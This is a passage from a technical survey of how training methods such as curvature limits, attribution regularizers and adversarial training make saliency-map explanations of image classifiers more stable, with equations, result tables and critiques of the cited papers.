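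$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \le \|\delta\|\, C\, e^{\|\delta\| C},$$

which is roughly $\|\delta\|\,C_f(x)$ for small steps. The measure is close to the ratio in the derivation above, but it also counts curvature that only changes the gradient's length.

Computing $C_f$ during training would be slow, so Srinivas and colleagues limit the curvature through the network's layers. For two one-dimensional layers, $f(x) = f_2(f_1(x))$, the chain rule gives

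$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \frac{f_1''}{f_1'} + \frac{f_2''}{f_2'}\, f_1' .$$

Each layer thus contributes its own relative curvature, multiplied by the slope of the layers before it. A similar bound holds for full networks. The bound doesn't depend on data, so it applies at every input, not just near the training images.

Their design, the low-curvature neural network (LCNN), limits both factors. For the curvature of each layer, it uses a shifted softplus,

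$$s_0(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1 + e^{\beta z}}{2} .$$

As $\beta$ goes to zero, ordinary softplus grows without limit, while the shifted version approaches the straight line $z/2$. This lets training adjust $\beta$ separately in each layer, with a penalty on large values. For the slopes, the design divides every weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can stretch its input by more than a factor of one. Batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the activations, gets a trainable upper limit $\gamma$ on its stretching factor. The explanation term is

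$$R(\theta) = \lambda_\beta \sum_i \beta_i + \lambda_\gamma \sum_j \log \gamma_j .$$

If $R$ is zero, the network is linear. $R$ contains no second derivatives. The curvature bound multiplies the slopes of successive layers, which made it too unstable to train on, so $R$ replaces the product with a sum.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks on the test images of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The "natural" network uses softplus with $\beta = 1{,}000$, which is almost ReLU but has a Hessian that can be measured. CURE, an earlier method, estimates $Hv$ from the difference between the gradients at two nearby points.

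| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Relative curvature | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4 |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3 |
| LCNN and gradient-norm penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0 |

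The LCNN cuts relative curvature to about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. Softplus with weight decay, the simpler recipe from Dombrowski and colleagues, does equally well and trains as fast as the natural network, while an LCNN takes 1.6 times as long. The LCNN does better only when combined with the gradient-norm penalty, and Srinivas and colleagues did not combine that penalty with the simpler recipe. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) later compared other methods in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They found that an explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as much computation as raising the learning rate, which also lowers input curvature.

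Srinivas and colleagues suggest why the gradient-norm penalty reduces relative curvature to a third, and the two-class formula makes their reason concrete. When the loss Hessian is divided by the length of the loss gradient, its first term contributes $(1-q)\|\nabla m\|$ and its second at most $\|\nabla^2 m\|/\|\nabla m\|$. Smaller logits reduce the first contribution and leave the second unchanged. But with two classes, the first term doesn't change the gradient's direction, so part of the measured improvement could occur without any ranking becoming more stable. The experiments don't show how large this part is with 100 classes.

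The same formula may explain another result that Srinivas and colleagues leave open. Gradients and Hessians were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the relative curvature of the natural network differed by only 2.5%. Networks are usually more confident about training images, so $q$ is smaller for those images. Apart from the factor $1-q$, both the gradient and the Hessian are proportional to $q$, so $q$ largely cancels in their ratio.

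When random noise was added to the inputs, the gradients of the LCNN with the gradient-norm penalty changed about a tenth as much, relative to their length, as those of the natural network. This matches the drop in relative curvature from 271 to 25. But the noise was very small, with a total length of at most 0.1, or about 0.002 for each of the 3,072 input values. The measure also counts changes in the gradient's length as well as its direction, and Srinivas and colleagues report no rank correlations or attribution attacks in this test.

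Their attacks on predictions show that a network's gradients can become more stable without its predictions becoming much more robust. When an attacker could change the image by a total length of 0.1, accuracy was 37.6% for the natural network and 39.7% for the LCNN, although the LCNN had a quarter of the natural network's relative curvature. The gradient-norm penalty alone raised accuracy to 61.1%, and combining it with the LCNN gave 63.4%. The size of the gradient largely determines how far such small changes to the image can raise the loss, while relative curvature determines how much they can change the gradient itself.

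## Training against the worst-case change in attribution

Most of the penalties in the previous section apply only at the training inputs, so they can miss a nearby point where the attribution is very different. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) therefore looks for a nearby image that produces a large change in attribution for each training image, and adjusts the weights during training to make that change smaller.

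They measure the change with a variant of Integrated Gradients. It attributes the task loss instead of the class score, and its baseline is the training image $x$ instead of a black image. For a perturbed copy $x'$, the scores $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ therefore divide the change in loss between the two images among the pixels. If $s$ measures the overall size of these scores, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big)\Big].$$

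### The two-step loop

Each update has an attack step and a gradient step. The attack step keeps the weights fixed. It starts from a random point near $x$, repeatedly moves $x'$ in the direction that increases the inner term, and pulls $x'$ back whenever a pixel has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues used 40 such moves and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The gradient step then keeps $x'$ fixed and updates the weights to reduce the objective at that point.

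Both steps differentiate Integrated Gradients and so need second derivatives. The software approximates the average with gradients at $m$ points between $x$ and $x'$. Chen and colleagues used 50 points in the gradient step and 5 or 10 in the attack step, because the attack step runs many times per update.

They tested two choices of $s$. IG-NORM adds up the absolute scores:

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{x'} \big\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big\|_1 .$$

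IG-SUM-NORM uses the plain sum of the scores plus $\beta$ times that norm. With $\lambda = 1$, this becomes

$$\max_{x'} \Big\{\ell(x',y) + \beta\,\big\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big\}.$$

### Why the plain sum gives adversarial training

By completeness, the scores add up to the change in loss, $\ell(x',y) - \ell(x,y)$. If $s$ is just the sum and $\lambda = 1$, the objective for one image is

$$\ell(x,y) + \max_{x'} \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = \ell(x,y) + \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y) - \ell(x,y)\big] = \max_{x'} \ell(x',y).$$

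The last step works because $\ell(x,y)$ does not depend on $x'$. The result is ordinary adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst nearby input. This also explains why $\ell(x',y)$ appears in IG-SUM-NORM.

A sum is a weak measure of change because positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose moving to $x'$ raises the loss by 5 through one pixel and lowers it by 5 through another. The scores $(5, -5)$ sum to zero, as they would if nothing had changed, but their $\ell_1$ norm is 10. Adversarial training does not penalize such an $x'$, so it controls attributions only indirectly.

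The gradient-norm penalty is another special case. With a single gradient, taken at $x$, the scores become $(x' - x) \odot \nabla_x \ell$, and their largest norm is $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$. Limiting the Euclidean length of the change instead, and squaring the norm, gives the squared-length version from the previous section. IG-NORM uses more points along the path, so it also accounts for how the gradient changes away from $x$.

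### The linear case

For a linear classifier, Chen and colleagues prove that the norm and the sum lead to the same objective. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss $g(-y\,w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases, as in logistic regression. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective for one input is then

$$g\big(-y\,w \cdot x + \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big).$$

With $w = (2, -1)$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the input $(1,1)$ with label $+1$, the margin $y\,w \cdot x$ is 1. The worst perturbation lowers $x_1$ by 0.1, which reduces the margin by 0.2, and raises $x_2$ by 0.1, which reduces it by another 0.1. The margin falls to 0.7, and the logistic loss rises from 0.313 to 0.403. Integrated Gradients splits this rise between the two features in the same 2:1 ratio, giving scores of 0.060 and 0.030. Both scores are positive, so their $\ell_1$ norm equals their sum, which is the rise in loss.

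Some perturbations here also produce scores that cancel. At $(1.05, 1.1)$ the margin is still 1, and the scores are $-0.027$ and $0.027$. But their norm of 0.054 is smaller than the 0.090 above, so the attack step would not select this point. In a deep network the slope varies along the path, and cancelling scores can have the larger norm.

Like the gradient penalties, the norm can also fall simply because the function becomes flatter, with no change in any ranking.

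### How much adversarial training already achieves

Chen and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). They attacked the attributions of correctly classified test images with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues. The table shows results for Flower and Fashion-MNIST. Overlap is the top-$k$ intersection, with $k = 1{,}000$ on Flower and 100 on Fashion-MNIST. "Accuracy under attack" is measured with separate attacks on the predicted label.

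| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Overlap (%) | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Natural | 86.76 | 0.00 | 8.12 | 0.498 |
| Flower | Adversarial | 83.82 | 41.91 | 55.87 | 0.778 |
| Flower | IG-NORM | 85.29 | 24.26 | 64.68 | 0.759 |
| Flower | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35 | 47.06 | 66.33 | 0.797 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Natural | 90.86 | 0.01 | 39.01 | 0.461 |
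| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 85.73 | 73.01 | 46.12 | 0.625 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-NORM | 85.13 | 65.95 | 59.22 | 0.617 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.44 | 70.26 | 72.08 | 0.675 |

On Flower, IG-SUM-NORM raises the overlap by 58 points over natural training. Adversarial training alone raises it by 48, and the attribution term adds the other 10. Adversarial training also accounts for most of the gain in overlap on MNIST (62%) and GTSRB (74%), but for only 7 of the 33 points on Fashion-MNIST. When the improvement is measured by Kendall's $\tau$ instead, adversarial training accounts for 77% of it even on Fashion-MNIST, so the benefit of the attribution term depends heavily on the measure.

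The accuracy figures for Flower are imprecise because the test set contains only 136 images. Natural training classified 118 of them correctly, adversarial training 114 and IG-SUM-NORM 112. The two-image difference between the last two is too small to conclude that the attribution term reduces accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, which has a large test set, all three robust methods lose more than five percentage points of accuracy, and almost all of this loss already occurs with adversarial training alone.

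Chen and colleagues say that their networks have consistently more robust attributions than adversarially trained ones. This is true of IG-SUM-NORM on all four datasets, but IG-NORM has a lower $\tau$ than adversarial training on Flower and Fashion-MNIST. When they repeated the test with the input gradient as the explainer, adversarial training did better than IG-SUM-NORM on Fashion-MNIST, with an overlap of 58% against 55%. The large gain on that dataset therefore seems to be specific to Integrated Gradients, the explainer in the loss.

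### A term that training barely reduced

Chen and colleagues admit that training did not minimise their objective well. After training with IG-NORM on MNIST, the task loss was typically about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. They suggest that the second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architectures may be unsuited to robust attributions. Training became more erratic as they made the networks deeper.

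By completeness, the changes in attribution sum to the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$. If a network classifies an image correctly among ten classes, it gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.1, so the loss is at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. If it classifies both $x$ and $x'$ correctly, the loss can change by at most 2.3. The IG-NORM network classified 81% of the MNIST test images correctly even under attacks on the label. For images like these, a norm of 10 or more means that at least three quarters of it cancels in the sum. Most of the remaining term therefore probably consisted of cancelling changes, which IG-NORM should reduce but adversarial training does not penalize.

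The results also varied with $m$, the number of points in the gradient step. Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM on MNIST with ten values of $m$. The overlap was 71.4% with 50 points, 63.6% with 60 and 59.7% with 100, compared with 62.6% for adversarial training. There is no obvious reason why a finer approximation would make attributions less stable, so these differences probably come from erratic training. Chen and colleagues chose 50 points because that value gave the most stable attributions, which makes the advantage of IG-NORM look more reliable than it is.

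### Comparing the attributions that users see

The training term differs from the stability test, which compares two saliency maps, each computed against a baseline other than the image itself, usually a black image. The training term runs Integrated Gradients directly from $x$ to $x'$. For example, with $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, the attribution is $(0.5, 0.5)$ at $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ at $(1,2)$, so each score grows by 0.5. Integrated Gradients from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$ gives $(0,1)$, which has the same total but assigns all of it to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changes.

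Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, close this gap with a more general objective:

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{x'} D\big(\phi(x'), \phi(x)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ can be any differentiable explainer and $D$ any smooth measure of dissimilarity. IG-NORM uses Integrated Gradients with baseline $x$ for $\phi$ and the sum of absolute differences for $D$. Annotators could also supply a target attribution to replace $\phi(x)$. In their method AAT, Ivankay and colleagues use Integrated Gradients from a black baseline and $D = (1 - r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation. A second version, AdvAAT, also computes the task loss at $x'$, so it includes adversarial training.

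AAT has no adversarial loss, and it can make attributions stable without making predictions robust. On Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, natural training gave an accuracy of 89.1% and a top-300 overlap of 0.08. AAT raised the overlap to 0.91 and kept accuracy at 88.4%, while adversarial training reached an overlap of 0.81 at an accuracy of 80.0%. Under attacks meant to change the predicted label, however, the AAT network's accuracy fell to 0.02%, against 68.2% for the adversarially trained network. AAT lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it reduced accuracy from 89.9% to 73.7%.

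The choice of test attack weakens this evidence. The attack took only seven steps (Chen and colleagues used 50 or 100) and had the same settings as the training attack, so the networks may have learned to resist that particular search. It also replaces the second derivative of ReLU with that of softplus, and the measured overlap changed considerably with the softplus parameter $\beta$. At extreme values of $\beta$, the attack could no longer find damaging inputs, which makes a network look stable when it isn't.

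Ivankay and colleagues documented the third problem themselves. They trained MNIST networks from seven kinds of random starting weights and attacked their gradient maps. The adversarially trained networks all had accuracies between 98.8% and 99.1%, but their overlap ranged from 0.11 to 0.40. AAT narrowed this range to between 0.30 and 0.39. Researchers who train with each method only once, from a single kind of starting weights, could easily mistake such variation for the effect of the method.

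### Changes in important and unimportant pixels

IG-NORM gives equal weight to equal changes in any pixel's attribution. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) argues that a change matters more in a pixel with a high attribution score, and replaces the norm with two new terms.

Their class-contrastive term controls the shape of the attributions. It computes one attribution for the correct class and one for the most likely wrong class, and turns each into a probability distribution over the pixels, $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$. With $u$ for the uniform distribution, the term is

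$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p_{\text{true}}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. Minimising it spreads the attribution for the wrong class evenly over the image and concentrates the attribution for the correct class on a few pixels. This assumes that a compact object determines the label. If a network recognises a beach from the whole scene, a faithful attribution should be spread out, and the term would push the network away from using the scene.

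The weighted term penalizes each pixel based on its original score $A$ and the change $\Delta$ in that score under the perturbation. The penalty is $|\Delta|$ if the two have opposite signs and $|A\Delta|$ if they have the same sign. A rise of 0.1 therefore adds a penalty of 0.05 for a pixel that scored 0.5, but only 0.005 for one that scored 0.05. A fall of 0.1 adds 0.1 for both. As a result, an unimportant pixel can climb from 0.05 to 0.55, overtaking a pixel at 0.5, with a penalty of just 0.025. Yet Sarkar and colleagues name large changes in low-scoring pixels as a cause of unstable attributions. Their definition of $\Delta$ also treats Integrated Gradients from $x$ to $x'$ as the difference between two maps with a black baseline. The example $x_1 x_2$ shows that this is wrong for single features.

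Even so, overlap increased in the experiments, from 72.1% with IG-SUM-NORM to 81.5% on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy stayed at 85.4%, and from 66.3% to 69.5% on Flower. On Fashion-MNIST, the contrastive term alone reached 78.8% and the weighted term alone 79.1%, so either one provides most of the gain. The contrastive term's effect is surprising because it never compares the original image with the perturbed one. A plausible reason is that a concentrated attribution has wide gaps between high and low scores, so small changes rarely move a pixel into or out of the top $k$.

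Sarkar and colleagues also compared the new attributions with those of a naturally trained network on the original images. On Flower, the Spearman correlation was 0.90 for their method, 0.80 for IG-SUM-NORM and 0.72 for adversarial training. They present this as evidence of quality. It is evidence that their method changes the attribution ranking less than the other two do, but a map that resembles the naturally trained network's map is not necessarily faithful to the new network.

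### The angle between attributions and the order of scores

The stability tests mostly use ranks, while the norm measures distances. Consider the attribution $(3,2,1)$ and two changed versions, $(5,2,1)$ and $(2,3,1)$. The absolute changes add up to 2 in both cases, but $(5,2,1)$ keeps the order and $(2,3,1)$ swaps the top two features. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, therefore penalise the angle between two attributions:

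$$R = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big).$$

In the example, the cosine is 0.98 for $(5,2,1)$ and 0.93 for $(2,3,1)$, so it correctly favours the version with the same order.

They support this choice, which they call IGR (integrated gradients regularizer), with a theorem that a higher cosine with the original attribution implies a Kendall correlation at least as high on average. The theorem requires all scores to be non-negative. It also requires that a sequence of swaps and reductions of single scores lead from the closer attribution to the more distant one without the cosine ever rising. A higher cosine does not guarantee a higher Kendall correlation for any particular pair. For example, the version $(9,2,1)$ preserves the order perfectly, but its cosine of 0.92 is lower than that of $(2,3,1)$. Integrated Gradients also produces negative scores, which the theorem does not cover.

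Wang and Kong reject the Pearson correlation used in AAT because it can swing between $-1$ and 1 when the scores are nearly equal. For example, $(1.01, 1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1, 1.01)$ have a Pearson correlation of $-1$ and a cosine of 0.9999. But Kendall's $\tau$ is also $-1$ here, since every pair of features has reversed order. If the aim is to preserve ranks, the Pearson correlation is the better measure in this case, because the cosine barely reflects the reversal.

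IGR also skips the search for the input that changes the attribution most. It adds a stability penalty to existing forms of adversarial training and reuses the inputs they already find, which raise the loss but may not change the attribution much. It worked best with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predicted probabilities at $x$ and $x'$. Adding IGR to TRADES raised the overlap on Fashion-MNIST from 57.0% to 80.6% and accuracy from 78.8% to 80.6%. On CIFAR-10, the overlap rose only from 78.3% to 80.3%.

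The results were less favourable with standard adversarial training. The overlap on MNIST fell slightly, from 34.4% to 33.4%, although Wang and Kong state that adding IGR improved every baseline. On Fashion-MNIST it rose from 32.0% to 53.4%, but accuracy dropped from 89.8% to 81.0%.

These tests also show that one can learn little by comparing overlap figures from different papers. IG-SUM-NORM reached only 57.3% on Fashion-MNIST in these tests, compared with the 72.1% that Chen and colleagues reported, but the networks differed and the attack could change each pixel by 0.3 instead of 0.1.

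Wang and Kong also offer a mechanism, showing that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and random weights, the cosine between two attributions depends approximately on how many hidden units are active for both inputs. This fits the account in the previous section, where the gradient of a ReLU network changes only when a unit switches on or off. In their experiments, the share of units in the same state for $x$ and $x'$ rose with IGR. Standard adversarial training on MNIST raised this share only from 0.40 to 0.43 and did not make attributions more stable.

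Ranking-based training works on the order of the scores more directly. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) and the related *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* define the thickness of a ranking. For a feature $i$ that ranks above $j$ at $x$, it is the probability that $i$ still ranks above $j$ at an input $x'$ drawn at random from the neighbourhood of $x$. A probability of this kind is hard to optimise, so training uses the average gap

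$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\phi_i(x') - \phi_j(x')\big].$$

Only pairs with one feature inside the top $k$ and one outside it are included. For an MNIST image with $k = 100$, this reduces the number of pairs from 306,936 to 68,400. Swaps within the top 100 are not penalized, just as they don't affect the overlap measure.

The average gap is an imperfect substitute for the probability. If the gap is always 1, the order never changes. If the gap is 10 for half of the inputs and $-1$ for the rest, the average is higher, at 4.5, but the order reverses for half of the inputs. Multiplying all scores by ten also increases the average gap tenfold without making any ranking more stable. And since thickness is an average over a neighbourhood, a single input in that neighbourhood can have a very different ranking even when thickness is high.

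### Attributions that move with the image

A person who flips a photograph expects the highlighted regions to flip with it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, train for this property instead of resistance to tiny pixel changes. For a transformation $t$ such as a flip, they want

$$\phi(t(x)) \approx t(\phi(x)).$$

The method replaces gradients with a search over image regions. The search divides the image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the region that best supports the prediction. It stops when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. For the transformed image, the loss requires the corresponding region to score highest at every step. If $q(r^*)$ is the score of that region and $q(r)$ the score of another candidate, the penalty is $\mathrm{relu}(q(r) - q(r^*) + \delta)$, where $\delta$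 is a required margin. Another term penalizes the final selection if it falls short of the same stopping threshold. The method applies this loss only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the stability of a vision transformer's attributions under flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%. The stability score measures the overlap of the selected regions, with a penalty for large ones, so 0.27 is still low. Insertion and deletion scores also improved, but this evidence is weaker because the training loss itself rewards confident predictions from a few visible regions, much like the loss of ID-ExpO. Jiao and colleagues also tested how well the attributions located the object. The search-based explainer clearly improved, but the results for a gradient-based explainer were mixed. The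 preprint still contains notes about missing numbers.

Two earlier methods train for the same kind of consistency using gradient-based maps. In these tests, they left search-based stability at 0.13 to 0.15, no better than before, so training one explainer to be consistent evidently does not necessarily stabilise another. The comparison also includes R2ET, apparently a form of the ranking-based training above, which reduced a pre-trained transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 81.4% to 77.2%.

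### Scores that move by a few pixels

Most of the evidence in this section depends on top-$k$ overlap. Kamath and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this measure overstates fragility when high scores move by only a few pixels. Suppose the 28 highest scores in an MNIST image form a vertical line one pixel wide. If the line moves one pixel to the right, the overlap falls from 100% to zero, even though a person would see almost the same map. The overlap would also be zero if the line jumped to the far side of the image, which a person would see as a completely different map.

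A measure can allow for locality by counting a high score as preserved if another high score lies within one pixel of it. The small shift then scores 100% and the jump still scores zero. Naturally trained networks look less fragile under this measure wherever the scores only moved to neighbouring pixels. It would probably reduce the fragility that Ghorbani and colleagues reported for random noise, but not for the attack that moved the high scores from a truck to a cloud.

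The overlap also depends on the shape of the map. A shift of one pixel leaves 90 of the 100 highest scores in place if they form a $10 \times 10$ block, but can leave none if they are isolated pixels. Training that makes maps smoother can therefore raise the overlap even if the scores move just as far. Some of the gain from 8% to 56% on Flower may come from this effect, since adversarial training is known to produce coherent maps. A stability test would have to report how far the scores moved to distinguish smoother maps from scores that move less.

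Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that existing tests largely ignore changes in the network's output and reveal weaknesses of the network instead of the explainer. Testing the network is appropriate for the methods in this section, because training changes the network. The point about outputs is more serious. An attribution attack must preserve the predicted class, but it can still change the score for that class, and a faithful attribution should then change too. For example, on the linear function $2x_1 + x_2$ from the first section, raising $x_2$ from 1.9 to 2.1 at $x_1 = 1$ changes both the output and the top feature of Integrated Gradients, and the attributions before and after the change are both correct.

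## Why adversarially trained models give more coherent saliency maps

Adversarial training has no loss term for explanations, yet it accounted for most of the gain in overlap on three of the four datasets that Chen and colleagues used. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss for every pixel on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, only clipping and rescaling the values for display. The maps of naturally trained networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would notice.

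They also changed test images by following the gradient a long way in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, they allowed changes of up to 4.7 in Euclidean distance, compared with 0.314 in training. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original when the network was naturally trained, but often looked like an example of another class when it was adversarially trained.

Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments "only exploratory", and the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims about robust networks matching human vision rest mostly on visualisations. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that because people ignore tiny pixel changes, a network trained to ignore them too will depend on features closer to those people use. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the gradient at a particular image should trace the object in it. Later work offers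 more specific explanations based on alignment, sparsity and the directions in which images vary.

### Training on the worst nearby image

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst input within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

The training loop alternates between an attack step and a gradient step, as in the previous section, but the attack raises the task loss instead of the change in attribution. With a limit on each pixel, the attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats

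$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + a\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big),$$

where $a$ is the step size.

Researchers can limit the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead of the change in each pixel. The two limits affect saliency maps differently, which helps test the explanations below.

### Alignment between an image and its gradient

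Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier with two classes. It computes the score $z \cdot x$ and predicts the class from the sign. Its gradient is $z$, and the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different prediction is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|x \cdot z|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\angle(x, z)| .$$

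For $x = (3,4)$, this distance is 3 if $z = (1,0)$ and 5 if $z = (3,4)$. The classifier is most robust at $x$ when its gradient points in the same direction as the image. Etmann and colleagues replace $z$ in the middle expression with the gradient of any network and call the result the alignment. In the linear case, robustness equals alignment.

Most of this argument carries over to ReLU networks. Let $m(x)$ be the margin between the scores of the predicted class and its closest competitor. Then $m(x) = x \cdot \nabla m(x) + \beta(x)$, where $\beta$ is the contribution of the network's bias terms, and so

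$$\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|} \le \frac{|x \cdot \nabla m(x)|}{\|\nabla m(x)\|} + \frac{|\beta(x)|}{\|\nabla m(x)\|} .$$

The left side estimates the distance to the decision boundary, so a robust network must have either well-aligned gradients or a large bias contribution. Without bias terms, the estimated distance equals the alignment.

To test this, Etmann and colleagues made networks more robust with the gradient-norm penalty instead of adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned an ImageNet network with a range of penalty weights. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, though on MNIST it then levelled off. However, they saw no correlation between robustness and alignment across individual images within a single ImageNet network.

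The rise in median alignment on ImageNet is also weaker evidence than it looks. Without the absolute value, the median of $x \cdot \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ was about zero, so the gradient pointed against the image roughly as often as towards it. Etmann and colleagues note that the median alignment therefore measures how widely these values are spread.

Alignment also depends on how pixels are encoded. If $x = z = (3,4)$ and we subtract 3.5 from both features, adjusting the bias to keep every prediction the same, the distance to the boundary is still 5 but the alignment drops to 0.1. A more basic problem is that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient can't trace a dog in one picture and a boat in the next. The linear argument therefore explains why robust networks have better-aligned gradients on average, but not why each map follows its own image.

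### A limit on each pixel favours sparse gradients

For a small budget, the loss changes by about $\nabla_x \ell \cdot \delta$. If each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. This gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 ,$$

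where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. With a Euclidean limit, the added term is $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_2$ instead.

The two norms favour different models. Suppose a linear score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has to reach 2 at the input $(2,1)$. The weights with the smallest sum of absolute values are $(1,0)$, which use only the stronger feature, while those with the smallest Euclidean length are $(0.8, 0.4)$, which use both. Training against per-pixel attacks should therefore remove weak features. Tsipras and colleagues saw this in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Natural training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation.

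Chalasani and colleagues measured higher sparsity in the attributions of adversarially trained networks in 2020 and gave a theoretical explanation for linear classifiers. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They study a close relative of adversarial training that adds weight decay and a penalty on how much the score can worsen within distance $\varepsilon$. As the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow, and $\varepsilon$ and the weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

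$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B} .$$

Here $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network of this type, however wide, can represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight decay to $\varepsilon$. So when several classifiers fit the data equally well, training selects one with small gradients in the $\ell_1$ norm. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, where both classes are equally likely inside a square. Inside the square, training against per-pixel attacks gave a decision boundary that ran mostly parallel to the axes, so the gradient depended on one feature at a time. Training against Euclidean attacks gave a roughly diagonal boundary.

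The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or standard adversarial training with cross-entropy, but experiments on larger networks agree with it. Since an $\ell_1$ norm can also fall because all gradients shrink, the most useful results are those for the Hoyer sparsity, which ignores scale:

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|u\|_1/\|u\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1} .$$

Hoyer sparsity is 0 if all $d$ scores have the same magnitude and 1 if only one score is non-zero. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it rose with the per-pixel limit used in training, but weight decay barely affected it. Adversarial training with a Euclidean limit reduced the $\ell_1$ norm but did not increase Hoyer sparsity, as the theory predicts.

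However, a sparse map is not necessarily coherent. Lunk and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer to tell frogs from ships. The Hoyer sparsity of its maps was 0.12 after natural training and 0.20 after adversarial training. If the scores for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent Gaussian noise, the Hoyer sparsity would be about 0.21. Randomly shuffling a map's pixels would destroy any outline of an object but leave the Hoyer sparsity unchanged.

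Coherence seems to have a source other than the $\ell_1$ norm, which accounts for the extra sparsity under per-pixel limits. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with a Euclidean limit and followed the networks' gradients, recognisable features of other classes also appeared. Etmann and colleagues got clearer maps by penalising the Euclidean length of the gradient.

### Directions in which images do not vary

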